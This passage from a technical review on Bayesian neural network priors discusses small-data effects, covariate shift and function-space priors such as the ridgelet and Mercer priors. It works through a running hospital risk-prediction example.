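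Cheng and colleagues state that their results do not show priors to be unimportant, since they tested only simple families and fixed each prior's settings, including its scale, in advance. Priors that reflect the architecture, or that act on functions, could behave differently. They also had a small tuning budget and chose settings by accuracy, which may have hurt the quality of the probabilities. Fixing the scale is an important restriction because, in the hospital's untrained network, changing only the scale changed the predictions drastically, far more than swapping one bell-shaped curve for another of similar width.

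### Small datasets

All these benchmarks have tens of thousands of training examples, and the prior should matter least with this much data. The log posterior has one term for each example and a single term for the prior, so the prior's relative influence shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

The two priors on a patient's log-odds from the earlier example, N(0, 1) and N(0, 10²), show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one in ten of the earlier patients with the same readings fell ill. The predicted risk for the next such patient is then:

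| Earlier patients with these readings | Under N(0, 1) | Under N(0, 10²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 100 | 12% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 10.0% |

The relevant n is the number of informative cases, which can be much smaller than the size of the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, but a hospital with 10,000 records may have only a dozen patients with a rare combination of conditions. For those patients, the choice between these priors could still double the stated risk. The network also learns from similar patients, which helps, but the prior on the weights partly determines which patients it treats as similar.

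Direct evidence on small datasets is limited and mixed. Wenzel and colleagues compared the T = 1 posterior with MAP training under the same N(0, 1) prior as they reduced the training sets of their two networks. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network still performed well with less data, whereas the probabilities from MAP training became much worse. On IMDB, the Bayesian network deteriorated faster than MAP training. They call the results inconclusive, though they think the prior is partly responsible.

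Izmailov and colleagues also tested a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the same width as the hospital's, on five standard regression problems with 277 to 10,740 training examples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually gave better predictions than the alternatives at T = 1. This is encouraging for Bayesian averaging with a Gaussian prior, but they did not compare prior families on these problems.

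*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* compares priors on nine regression datasets. A temperature of T = 1 was best on all of them, and no prior was best overall. The Student-t had the lowest median error on four datasets, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The paper describes the priors as performing very similarly, but on a dataset about power generation the Gaussian's median error was nearly twice the Student-t's, and on one about the energy use of buildings the Student-t's was about twice the Gaussian's. The sampler had not converged, so it is unclear whether the priors caused these gaps. A standard diagnostic, which should be close to 1 when separate runs agree, was between 1.5 and 2.5. The paper advises caution in interpreting these results.

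The prior matters most clearly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and so starts with almost no data. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of each possible action. In the Bayesian version, the program uses the posterior to decide which actions to try, so a poor prior can affect which data it collects. They found a cold posterior effect in simplified Atari games, even in the game on which they had tuned the method at T = 1. Trained weights from 18 environments had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior improved performance, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further.

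The likelihood was also wrong, because the prediction errors did not follow the normal distribution the method assumes. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore cannot attribute the whole cold posterior effect to the prior. But the gains from replacing the prior are a separate result, from a setting where early mistakes are harmful and data are scarce, as can happen when a hospital starts using a new treatment.

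## What does the prior do when new cases differ from the training data?

Cheng and colleagues found that the choice among simple prior families changes a network's predictions very little when test cases come from the same source as the training data. But a hospital may buy a network trained elsewhere on data from different patients and equipment. Covariate shift means that the inputs of new cases follow a different distribution from the training inputs, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

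Under covariate shift, the prior can matter a great deal. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a result of the same group's sampling study. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the BNN sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat MAP training by more than five percentage points in accuracy. On heavily pixelated versions that people could still recognize, it labelled only 44% correctly, against 69% for MAP.

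### Inputs that are always zero

The hospital's network has ten inputs and fifty hidden units. Suppose input 10 is a laboratory test that the training hospital never recorded, so the database holds a 0 for every patient. Each of the fifty weights on this input is then multiplied by 0 for every patient in the training data. The lemma in *Dangers* shows that if the prior on such a weight is independent of the other weights, the weight's posterior is identical to its prior.

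The proof is short. Write u for the weight and r for all the remaining weights. Changing u changes no prediction for any training patient, so the likelihood p(D | u, r) is just p(D | r). The prior is p(u) p(r), and Bayes' rule gives

p(u, r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) p(u) / p(D) = p(r | D) p(u)

More patients of the same kind will sharpen p(r | D) but will never change p(u). In MacKay's ratio λ / (λ + α), λ is exactly zero for u.

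MAP training instead sets u to the peak of p(u), which is zero for a Gaussian. When a new patient has a real test result, it therefore has no effect on the MAP network's prediction. The BNN multiplies the test result by random draws from the prior and passes the product to the next layer. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that if the other weights are bounded and the new input is large enough, the class predicted by a sampled ReLU network will usually not depend on anything else in the patient's record.

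### A laboratory test at another hospital

The effect appears in logistic regression with a single weight that the training data don't constrain. A patient's known risk factors give log-odds of −2, a risk of 12%. At the new hospital, the patient's laboratory test result is 3. If the weight w on the test has an N(0, 1) prior, its posterior is also N(0, 1), and the patient's log-odds are −2 + 3w. MAP training sets w to zero, which gives a risk of 12%. Averaging the risk over the posterior gives about 28%.

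The averaged risk is higher, even though the log-odds still average −2, because a probability can rise from 12% much further than it can fall. If w is 1, the risk is 73%, and if w is −1, it is 0.7%. A reading of −3 would also give an averaged risk of 28%, since the prior is symmetric around zero.

As a single figure, 12% is easier to defend. It is roughly the share of patients with these risk factors who fell ill at the training hospital, whatever their test results would have been. If the new hospital's patients are similar, 12% is still right on average for everyone with these factors. Raising the estimate for everyone whose reading is far from zero, in either direction, would overstate the group's risk. But the Bayesian calculation also shows how uncertain this patient's risk is, which MAP training does not. With 95% probability, w lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which puts the risk between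 0.04% and 98%. A doctor who saw that range, rather than only "28%", would know to find out what the test means before acting.

Neither figure reflects a medical belief. The 28% depends on the laboratory's units. If the same blood sample reads 30 on a finer scale, the average becomes 47%, and if it reads 0.3 on a coarser one, the average is 12%. The MAP answer implies that the test is irrelevant, which the doctors who ordered it presumably do not believe. With the standard deviation of 0.26 from the earlier elicitation example, a doctor who thinks each unit doubles the odds would get a risk of about 52%, and one who thinks each unit halves them would get about 2%.

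Both 12% and 28% are below 50%, so a program that outputs only yes or no would give the same answer for both. With a hidden layer, that answer can change. Suppose the known inputs to a ReLU unit add up to zero, so the unit outputs 0. A reading of 3 adds 3u to that sum. ReLU sets negative sums to 0 and keeps positive ones, so the unit's output averages about 1.2. The random weights therefore shift the network's average output as well as spreading it out. In Bayesian linear regression, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues show that the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and an unfamiliar input only widens the uncertainty.

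### Inputs that always move together

An engineer could find a column of zeros and delete it, but the problem also arises when no single input is constant. Suppose the records list a patient's total hospital admissions, emergency admissions and planned admissions. At the training hospital, the total always equals the sum of the other two. For each hidden unit, the combination

(u_total − u_emergency − u_planned) / √3

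then has no effect on any training prediction, and its posterior is the same as its prior. At a hospital that also counts transfers in the total, a patient with three transfers breaks the rule. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the sum entering every hidden unit now contains a random term with a standard deviation of 1.7.

The general theorem covers any rule of the form Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = c₀ that all training cases obey. It assumes independent Gaussian priors with one shared variance on the first layer's weights and biases. The proof treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and rotates the axes of the input space so that one new axis points along the c's. Every training case is zero on that axis. Rotation leaves a Gaussian with one shared variance unchanged, so the rotated weights are still independent and the lemma applies. MAP training sets the weight on this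 axis to zero, while the BNN draws it from the prior. Convolutional networks have the same weakness when the small patches their filters process obey such a rule.

Very small datasets always contain rules of this kind. For example, 50 MNIST images are too few to determine the 785 weights of a first-layer unit. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 50 digits, the sampled BNN classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 66.4% for MAP training. With 100 digits the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal, 90.3% and 90.2%. A hospital with few patients and many inputs for each could therefore have this problem even if its patient population doesn't change.

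Some directions in weight space can keep their prior without being dangerous. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies one-layer ReLU networks with more units than the true function needs. Two units can replace one, for example if the first has the original weights multiplied by 0.8 and the second has them multiplied by 0.6. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, both the function and the Gaussian prior density stay the same. Even with unlimited data, the posterior remains spread over all such splits and still depends on the prior, but the predictions can become certain. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, 2026) likewise finds that surplus units make the posterior over weights resemble the prior.

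The difference is that Rügamer assumes the inputs can vary in every direction, so if rearranging the weights changes no prediction in the data, it changes none anywhere. The unused laboratory test violates that assumption, so a rearrangement that had no effect on predictions at one hospital changes them at the next.

### Results on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST digits and tested it on altered copies of the test images. The percentages of correct answers were:

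| Test images | MAP training | Variational inference | Sampled BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Resized | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightened | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Striped | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Outlines only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always black, so the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution after training. Random noise makes these pixels nonzero, and the sampled BNN loses more than half its accuracy. A more direct test supports this explanation. Adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the BNN but hardly affected the MAP-trained network. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

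Convolutional networks gave similar results. When the test images were photographs of house numbers instead of handwritten digits, the BNNs scored nearly 20 points lower than MAP-trained networks. The group also tried Laplace, Student-t and other bell-shaped priors at several scales, but none closed the gap in every case. Cooling the posterior helped with noise but made little difference on average.

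Variational inference is cruder than accurate sampling but withstood noise much better. In the earlier example of blood pressure in two arms, it greatly underestimated the uncertainty for a patient whose arms differed. The same error helps here because it reduces variation in the directions where the exact posterior copies the prior. Variational inference does not help with a column of zeros, because it gives each weight an independent distribution, which can match the prior exactly on a single unused weight. Deep ensembles are also robust, because each member is approximately a MAP solution.

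When an approximate method works well on shifted data, an engineer has little reason to credit the prior. The method may do well because it departs from the posterior that the prior implies.

### Priors designed for shift

Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior called EmpCov, N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a tiny constant. The prior variance is large in directions where the training inputs varied a lot. In directions where they did not vary at all, the variance is only ε, so the sampled weights stay near zero, as in MAP training. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it made the BNN competitive with deep ensembles, though MAP training still did better on images with altered contrast.

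EmpCov helped little with brightened or foggy digits. Brightening adds the same amount c to every pixel, so a filter's output shifts by c times the sum of its weights. If the shift is strongly negative, ReLU turns the whole output to zero. The group's second prior, SumFilter, keeps this shift small by favoring filters whose weights add up to about zero. It helped greatly with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise. In a further test, ten pixels revealed the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. EmpCov did not help there, because those pixels were among the ones that varied most.

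Unlike the standard Gaussian, these priors express beliefs that a person can state and dispute. EmpCov amounts to the belief that a direction in which the inputs never varied carries no information. That is sensible for the black border of a digit image but probably false for a laboratory test that one hospital did not record.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, note that an older prior, Zellner's g-prior, does the opposite of EmpCov, giving larger weights to inputs that vary little. They suspect that it suits problems in which informative inputs have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images. In the laboratory example, EmpCov would leave the patient's risk at about 12%. A g-prior, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero, would give the weight a very large variance and push the average towards 50%. The training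 hospital's data cannot show which is right.

Wang and Aitchison keep the prior unchanged and correct the inputs. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms the signals in each layer for a batch of new cases so that their means and covariances match those of the training data. It reuses the existing posterior samples, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images it outperformed plain deep ensembles, though it had the advantage of being given a batch of corrupted images first. Applied to the hospital's inputs, it would turn every laboratory reading back into 0, because that is the only value the training data contain. The predicted risk would be 12% again, and the doctor would have no sign that the test had been discarded.

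Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue instead that an unfamiliar input should make the model less certain. They let the prior depend on the new case. For yes-or-no outcomes, its density is proportional to the product of p(1 − p) over all the training cases and the new one, where p is the predicted probability. This favors weights that give probabilities near 1/2 before the outcomes are taken into account. In all six experiments on images with artificial shifts, an approximate version of their method was more accurate than three methods that measure how far a case lies from the training data.

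In the laboratory example, the exact formula gives the new patient an average risk of 50%, because only that patient's factor p(1 − p) contains w, and it makes every risk between 0 and 100% equally likely. A reading of 0.1 gives the same result, because nothing else limits the weight. Their software approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and would give a somewhat different figure. This prior is also hard to interpret as anyone's belief about the test, since it changes with each patient's reading. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a new patient's inputs don't change the analyst's beliefs about the weights until the outcome is known.

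### Uncertainty that falls when it should rise

An analyst might accept poor predictions on unfamiliar cases if the network's estimated epistemic uncertainty for them were high. This uncertainty should fall with more training data and rise with model size, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found instead that larger networks generally had lower estimated epistemic uncertainty, although they were no less accurate. This held for deep ensembles and for MC dropout, a method that switches off random units at prediction time and treats the varying outputs as posterior samples. In an ensemble trained on fewer than about a thousand CIFAR-10 images, uncertainty also fell as the training set shrank.

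The researchers then used epistemic uncertainty to tell photographs of house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 images. For large networks with little data, and for small networks with a lot, this worked worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar images received lower uncertainty than the familiar ones.

In a follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) counted how often ensembles behaved as expected. On CIFAR-10, moving to the next larger training set reduced uncertainty in only 42% of comparisons, and moving to the next smaller network in 15%. They prove that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty on average under the exact posterior, and conclude that the fault must lie in the approximation of the posterior.

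That conclusion is too strong, because their proof averages over the model's own predicted outcomes. With a poor prior, the rule can fail even when the calculation is exact. For the pessimistic analyst from the first section, the eight patients' outcomes raised the epistemic variance from 0.014 to 0.023 because they contradicted the prior.

Their remedy also acts through something like a prior. They train ten networks, one for each class, and make each slightly favor its own class, as if it had seen one invented example for every twenty real ones. With little data, the networks disagree, and uncertainty behaved as expected in at least 96% of comparisons on three datasets, without loss of accuracy. But the engineer built in the disagreement that appears when data are scarce, so its size reflects the chosen ratio of invented to real examples.

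Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the collapse in wider networks and offers another explanation. A wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, which would make separately trained wide networks agree even when the smaller networks inside each one disagree. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network trained on MNIST and recovered much of the missing uncertainty, but acknowledges that this does not prove the explanation. In the same experiments, wider networks became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so average uncertainty can fall without making uncertainty less useful for ranking cases.

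These experiments tested ensembles and dropout, not accurately sampled posteriors, and they don't show that every BNN has the problem. In *Know What You Don't Flow* (2026), which trains Bayesian networks on simulated particle collisions, the network with 6.4 million weights did give higher uncertainty estimates than one with 1.3 million when data were scarce. The paper attributes this to the instability of training very large Bayesian networks, so the higher figure may not measure missing knowledge. Looking at the weights directly would not settle whether it does. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), as a network with a Bayesian output layer was trained on more of the data, from 1% to 20%, its prediction errors and predictive uncertainty fell, but the spread of its weight posterior rose from 0.05 to 0.11.

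## Can the prior be placed on functions instead of weights?

At the hospital with the unfamiliar laboratory test, the weight prior alone decided how far a reading could move a patient's predicted risk. Nobody had chosen that effect, although a doctor could have given an opinion about it. Several research groups therefore let the user state a prior on functions and have a computer look for a weight prior that produces it.

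Matsubara and colleagues describe the usual approach. The user first specifies a Gaussian process (GP) that encodes what is known about the problem, and an algorithm then chooses a weight prior so that functions drawn from the network resemble draws from that GP. Specifying a GP takes a mean function and a kernel, which together often have fewer than a dozen adjustable numbers, whereas the hospital's network has 600 weights.

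Finding the GP that corresponds to a wide network takes only a routine calculation. In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) call the reverse problem, finding a network that behaves like a given GP, "notoriously difficult" and note that solutions or approximations exist for only a few kernels.

### What a kernel states about a curve

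Let f(x) be the log-odds of an illness at age x, and suppose the doctor's best guess before seeing any data is a risk of 12% at every age, which is a mean of −2. A popular choice is the kernel that fades with distance, now with an amplitude α:

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The amplitude α is the standard deviation of f at any one age. If α = 1, the risk at age 50 has a 95% probability of being between 1.9% and 49%. If the doctor finds 49% absurd for this illness, they can lower α to 0.5, which narrows the range to between 5% and 27%.

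The lengthscale ℓ controls how quickly the curve can change. With α = 1 and ℓ = 20 years, the log-odds at ages 40 and 50 have a correlation of 0.88, and the odds of illness probably change by a factor of no more than 2.6 between those ages. With ℓ = 5 years, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the factor could be as large as 13. A doctor who has treated patients of both ages can judge which of these is more realistic, but could not choose between two variances for u₇₁.

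The kernel also determines the model's predictions far from the data. Suppose the hospital has plenty of data showing a 12% risk at age 20 and no data on other ages. With ℓ = 20, the correlation between ages 20 and 80 is 0.01, so the risk at 80 could still be anywhere from about 2% to 49%. In the earlier ReLU example, the same data led to a predicted risk of 0.03% at age 80, with almost no uncertainty.

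Other kernels describe other shapes. A periodic kernel makes the correlation return to 1 after a full cycle, which suits an illness that peaks every winter. But with a constant mean, all these kernels give equal probability to a risk that falls with age and one that rises.

### The ridgelet prior

Matsubara and colleagues build their weight prior from the ridgelet transform, a mathematical tool from the 1990s. For a network with one hidden layer, the transform measures how strongly a function f resembles the output of a single hidden unit with incoming weights u and bias b:

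R[f](u, b) = ∫ ψ(u·x + b) f(x) dx

Here ψ is a function paired with the activation function φ, and a formula for ψ is available for tanh, ReLU and several others. A second integral, the dual transform, rebuilds f by adding up hidden units, each multiplied by its measured strength:

f(x) = ∫ φ(u·x + b) R[f](u, b) du db

A computer must replace both integrals by sums. It approximates the first with a grid of D points x₁, …, x_D in the input space, and the second with N hidden units whose incoming weights and biases come from independent normal distributions. The result is a neural network, and its outgoing weights are

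vᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where the numbers cᵢⱼ depend on ψ, the grid and the incoming weights of unit i. This is a recipe that turns any curve into outgoing weights. If the curve is a random draw from the GP, its values on the grid are jointly normal with some covariance matrix K, and so the outgoing weights are jointly normal with covariance C K Cᵀ, where C is the table of the cᵢⱼ. The ridgelet prior is this distribution. Unlike the standard Gaussian prior, it correlates the outgoing weights with each other and makes them depend on the incoming ones, which Matsubara and colleagues think is probably essential for imitating a GP chosen by the user.

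They prove a bound on the error for networks of finite size. It applies to one hidden layer, a bounded region of inputs and any GP whose mean and kernel are smooth enough. With probability 1 − δ, the root-mean-square difference between the GP draw and the network's version of it is everywhere at most a constant times

1/σᵤ + σᵤᵈ(σᵤ + 1)/σ_b + σ_b σᵤᵈ(σᵤ + 1)/D^(1/d) + σ_b σᵤᵈ(σᵤ + √log(1/δ))/√N

where σᵤ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the incoming weights and biases, and d is the number of inputs. Widening the incoming weights shrinks the term 1/σᵤ but enlarges the others, so the grid and the network must then grow as well. By choosing all four quantities suitably, one can make the error as small as one likes, which means that a single architecture can imitate essentially any smooth GP.

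The number of grid points needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Halving the grid term takes twice as many points when d = 1 and 1,024 times as many when d = 10, as in the hospital's network. With ten inputs, a grid with ten levels per input would have ten billion points. Matsubara and colleagues hope that real data vary along fewer directions than this worst case allows. Wider layers also need more computation. The time to evaluate the prior density grows with the cube of N, so a layer three times as wide takes about 27 times as long.

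They call their small experiments a proof of concept. With one input and a smooth kernel, a network needed about 3,000 hidden units before its draws were almost indistinguishable from the GP's. They then trained 500-unit networks on 43 months of carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii and predicted up to 23 months ahead. The ridgelet prior gave predictions closer to those of a periodic GP than independent weights did. In another test, the network filled in the missing centre of an image. Independent weights gave a nearly uniform patch, while the ridgelet prior gave something like the original. The researchers had deliberately matched the kernel's period to the spacing of the pattern in the image, so the test shows that the prior can carry knowledge into the network, but not where that knowledge would come from in practice. Among networks with one to five hidden layers of 10,000 units, the single-layer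 network came closest to the GP.

### Tuning the weight prior from samples

Tran and colleagues tune a family of weight priors until the network's functions resemble the GP's, rather than constructing a prior by formula. They measure resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the draws of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For one patient's log-odds, a normal distribution with standard deviation 17 is 12.8 away from one with standard deviation 1, because the shortest way to turn the first into the second is to divide every draw by 17, which moves the draws by 12.8 on average.

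Nobody can compute this distance exactly for whole functions, so their software estimates it from samples. In the regression experiments, it picks 100 inputs (70 training cases and 30 random points) and draws 128 functions from the GP and 128 from the network. It then trains a second network to score the two sets of functions as differently as possible, with a limit on how steeply the scores may change. After 200 training steps, the gap between the two average scores estimates the distance. The software makes one small change to the weight prior that reduces the gap, then starts again with new inputs.

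In the simplest family, each layer's weights share one variance and its biases share another. In the hierarchical family, each layer's variances are themselves random. The most flexible family passes draws from a normal distribution through a chain of adjustable transformations. With this family, the number of settings to tune grows with the number of weights, so the group used it only for fully connected networks.

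The method has no guarantee like the ridgelet bound. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of inputs picked at each step, but does not depend directly on the size of the dataset. For a network with one hidden layer, the tuning ran on a four-core laptop. Cross-validation found marginally better settings, but took more than a day on 512 processor cores to try 6,561 combinations.

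On most of the standard regression datasets, the tuned priors predicted better than N(0, 1) weights and deep ensembles. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, allow a closer look at where the gains come from:

| Network | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1), cold posterior | Tuned to GP | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, tuned to GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| PreResNet-20 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
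| VGG-16 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

Tuning the prior to the GP always helped, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points. Making the variance random, without a GP, helped VGG-16 by 4.6 points. Much of the improvement over N(0, 1) can therefore be had by treating the scale of the weights as unknown. The hierarchical tuned prior also beat a deep ensemble at every level of corruption on artificially corrupted images, for the one architecture reported in detail.

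### The Mercer prior

Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, want to avoid the ridgelet prior's cubic cost. They use Mercer's theorem, which splits a kernel into basic curves e₁, e₂, … with sizes λ₁, λ₂, …:

k(s, t) = Σₙ λₙ eₙ(s) eₙ(t)

A draw u from the GP is a sum of these curves, in which the coefficient cₙ of each curve is an independent normal variable with variance λₙ. Large coefficients on curves with small λₙ are improbable, and the penalty for a whole function is

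⟨u, S⁻¹u⟩ = Σₙ cₙ² / λₙ

where S stands for the operation of multiplying a function by the kernel and integrating. For Brownian motion, the jagged random path of a drifting particle, the basic curves are waves of rising frequency, and the tenth wave costs 361 times as much as the first at the same size. Alberts and Bilionis put the network's function u_w into this formula and define the prior on the weights as

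p(w) ∝ exp(−½⟨u_w, S⁻¹u_w⟩)

Stochastic-gradient sampling needs only rough estimates of this penalty, which it computes at each step from a few randomly chosen inputs and basic curves. The computation per step therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights. The sampler may still need many steps because it moves slowly. The method works with any architecture whose functions are smooth enough, and the user can design a kernel by choosing the curves and their sizes.

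Alberts and Bilionis offer numerical evidence that the network approaches the GP, but say that a proof is still missing. In their main test, they sampled 100,000 networks to imitate Brownian motion. They report a maximum covariance error of about 0.43 where the true value is 1, but describe it as less than 5%. These figures are inconsistent, and an error of 0.043 would fit the description. With 1,000 basic curves, the distribution of values at single time points matched that of Brownian motion, except near time zero. Extra layers made the match worse. They also applied the prior to helmet acceleration in a motorcycle crash, the carbon dioxide data and the heat conduction of spacecraft insulation. All these functions have a single input. With the popular kernel from the age example, calculations became unstable after roughly 100 basic curves, too few for a good imitation.

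### Does the Mercer density need a correction?

The penalty measures how improbable a function is, but the prior is a density on weights. Converting a density from one set of variables to another normally requires a factor for how much the change stretches or squeezes volume, and Alberts and Bilionis do not include one.

For example, suppose the target GP mixes two shapes of risk curve, a steady rise with age and a hump in middle age, each with an independent N(0, 1) coefficient. A tiny network has one outgoing weight v, and its hidden unit can compute either the full rise or one-tenth of the hump. The Mercer density is exp(−v²/2) for the rise and exp(−(v/10)²/2) for the hump. Integrated over v, these come to about 2.5 and 25, so the prior gives humps a probability of 91%, although both coefficients have the same distribution under the GP. This happens only because the unit's output is smaller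 when it computes the hump. The two shapes become equally probable if the densities are multiplied by 1 and 0.1, which are the amounts the function changes when v changes by one.

For any network with one hidden layer of N units, the penalty is vᵀQv, where v is the vector of outgoing weights and Q is an N × N matrix that depends on the incoming weights and biases. If those are fixed, the outgoing weights are normal with covariance Q⁻¹, which imitates the GP reasonably well. But the total probability of each choice of incoming weights and biases is proportional to 1/√det Q. This is largest when some units are nearly idle or nearly copies of each other, and such layers imitate the GP worst. The density therefore needs to be multiplied by √det Q, which removes the distortion and lets the user choose a proper prior for the incoming weights. Computing the determinant takes on the order of N³ operations,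 and the Mercer prior takes less computation than the ridgelet prior partly because it leaves this factor out.

Cutting off the list of basic curves causes a more serious problem. For the carbon dioxide data, Alberts and Bilionis used 11 basic curves and a network with 1,500 hidden units. The penalty can restrain at most 11 combinations of the outgoing weights, and the 48 observations at most another 48. At least 1,441 combinations can therefore grow without limit, so neither the prior nor the posterior has a finite total, the same fault Lee found in flat priors. In practice, the sampler starts from a fitted network and stops after a set number of steps, which keeps the curves reasonable but makes the answer depend partly on the starting point and the length of the run.

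The published result is some evidence of this. Every function drawn from the stated GP repeats exactly each year around a fixed upward line, so the uncertainty about a future March should equal the uncertainty about a past one. Alberts and Bilionis report that their network's uncertainty grows beyond the data and call this appropriate. Many scientists would agree for carbon dioxide, but that growth isn't part of the prior they wrote down. Their comparison with independent Gaussian weights also changes the architecture, from one wide layer to three layers of 64 units, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

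### A prior that includes the correction

Nalisnick and colleagues do include a change-of-variables factor in their predictive complexity prior. They ask the user for a belief about how far the network's predictions should stray from those of a simpler reference model, for example the same network with one layer fewer. The distance κ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. The prior then falls on τ, the variance shared by a group of weights:

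p(τ) = π(κ(τ)) · |dκ/dτ|

where π is the user's distribution for κ. They work through a linear regression with one input. If the input and the noise variance are both 1, the weight has an N(0, τ) prior and the reference model sets the weight to zero, the distance is κ = ½(τ − log(1 + τ)). Suppose the user gives κ an exponential distribution with rate 0.5, which implies a 39% probability that κ is below 1. That corresponds to τ below about 3.5. The formula with |dκ/dτ| gives this event 39%, as it should. Without the factor, it would get 51%, and the prior on τ would no longer state the user's belief.

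The factor is easy to compute here because κ and τ are single numbers that correspond one to one. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for ReLU networks with the usual likelihoods. It could not hold for all the weights at once, since many weight settings compute the same function. For real networks, they replace κ with an upper bound that they can estimate, which pulls the network more strongly towards the reference model. They report consistent improvements over uninformative and shrinkage priors. The method gains exactness by greatly restricting the beliefs a user can express. A belief about κ limits how much the extra layer may change the predictions, but it does not specify whether risk varies smoothly with age or follows the seasons.

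### Learning the activation function

The kernel of a wide network depends on its activation function as well as on the variances of its weights. Sendera and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight prior alone is usually not enough to match a GP, so they also adjust the activation function, which is itself a network with five units. They tune it together with the variances of ordinary Gaussian weight priors, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that has an exact formula for normal distributions. For a single output, the formula is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two distributions, so the tuning doesn't need a second network to estimate the distance.

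A network with one wide hidden layer was then enough to imitate smooth kernels closely. Because the weights keep simple independent priors, the wide-network theorem still applies, and the function prior approaches some GP, though not necessarily the one the user asked for. The tuning covered only inputs between −3 and 3, and the imitation broke down outside that range. Building the activation function from sines and cosines fixed this for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. Without that fix, a doctor's approval of the prior for patients aged 20 to 60 would not extend to an 80-year-old.

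A close match before training does not ensure one afterwards. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2024), a shorter workshop version of the work, compares its network with those of Tran and colleagues on a curve drawn from a known GP. Its network was closer to the GP before training (a distance of 7.0 against 7.5 to 8.1) but further away after training (10.8 against 5.6 to 6.8), although the text describes the method as matching or beating the earlier one on both counts. The longer paper reports better posteriors on the same kind of problem. The distance after training matters to the relative at the hospital because the 16% comes from the posterior.

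Sendera and colleagues also ran the largest test, on about two million records of household electricity use. Their network had an error of 0.0549, against 0.0566 for a standard approximate GP and 0.055 for an exact one. Making the lengthscale ten times shorter gave an error of 0.0550, and making it ten times longer gave 0.0560. So with this much data, even a badly wrong belief about smoothness reduced accuracy only slightly.

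Imitating a GP with a network is most useful for datasets of intermediate size, and for very large datasets that contain a few rare patients. The computation for exact GP predictions grows with the cube of the number of patients, so it is trivial for 200 patients and formidable for a million. A hospital with few patients, where the prior matters most, could use the GP directly and avoid the errors of the imitation. A hospital with millions of records needs a faster method, but its predictions will usually depend much less on the kernel.

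### Working on functions directly

Another approach, which Sun and colleagues published in 2019, uses no weight prior and places the user's GP prior directly on the network's outputs. Training fits a distribution over networks to the data while keeping it close to the GP, as measured by the KL divergence between the two distributions over functions.

That divergence is typically infinite. It compares how probable the two distributions make each outcome, and it is infinite whenever one distribution puts probability on something to which the other gives zero probability. The simplest network, f(x) = wx with one random weight, shows how this happens. Its outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 always satisfy f(2) = 2f(1), so the pair lies on a line in the plane. A GP with the kernel from the age example spreads its probability over the whole plane, and the probability that a draw lands exactly on the line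 is zero. The hospital's network has 600 weights, so its outputs for 601 different patients lie on a surface that also has zero probability under the GP. The divergence for those patients is therefore infinite, however sensible the network is. The same mismatch appears with Alberts and Bilionis's penalty, which is finite only for functions smoother than the GP's own draws. For kernels with infinitely many basic curves, the GP gives such functions zero probability.

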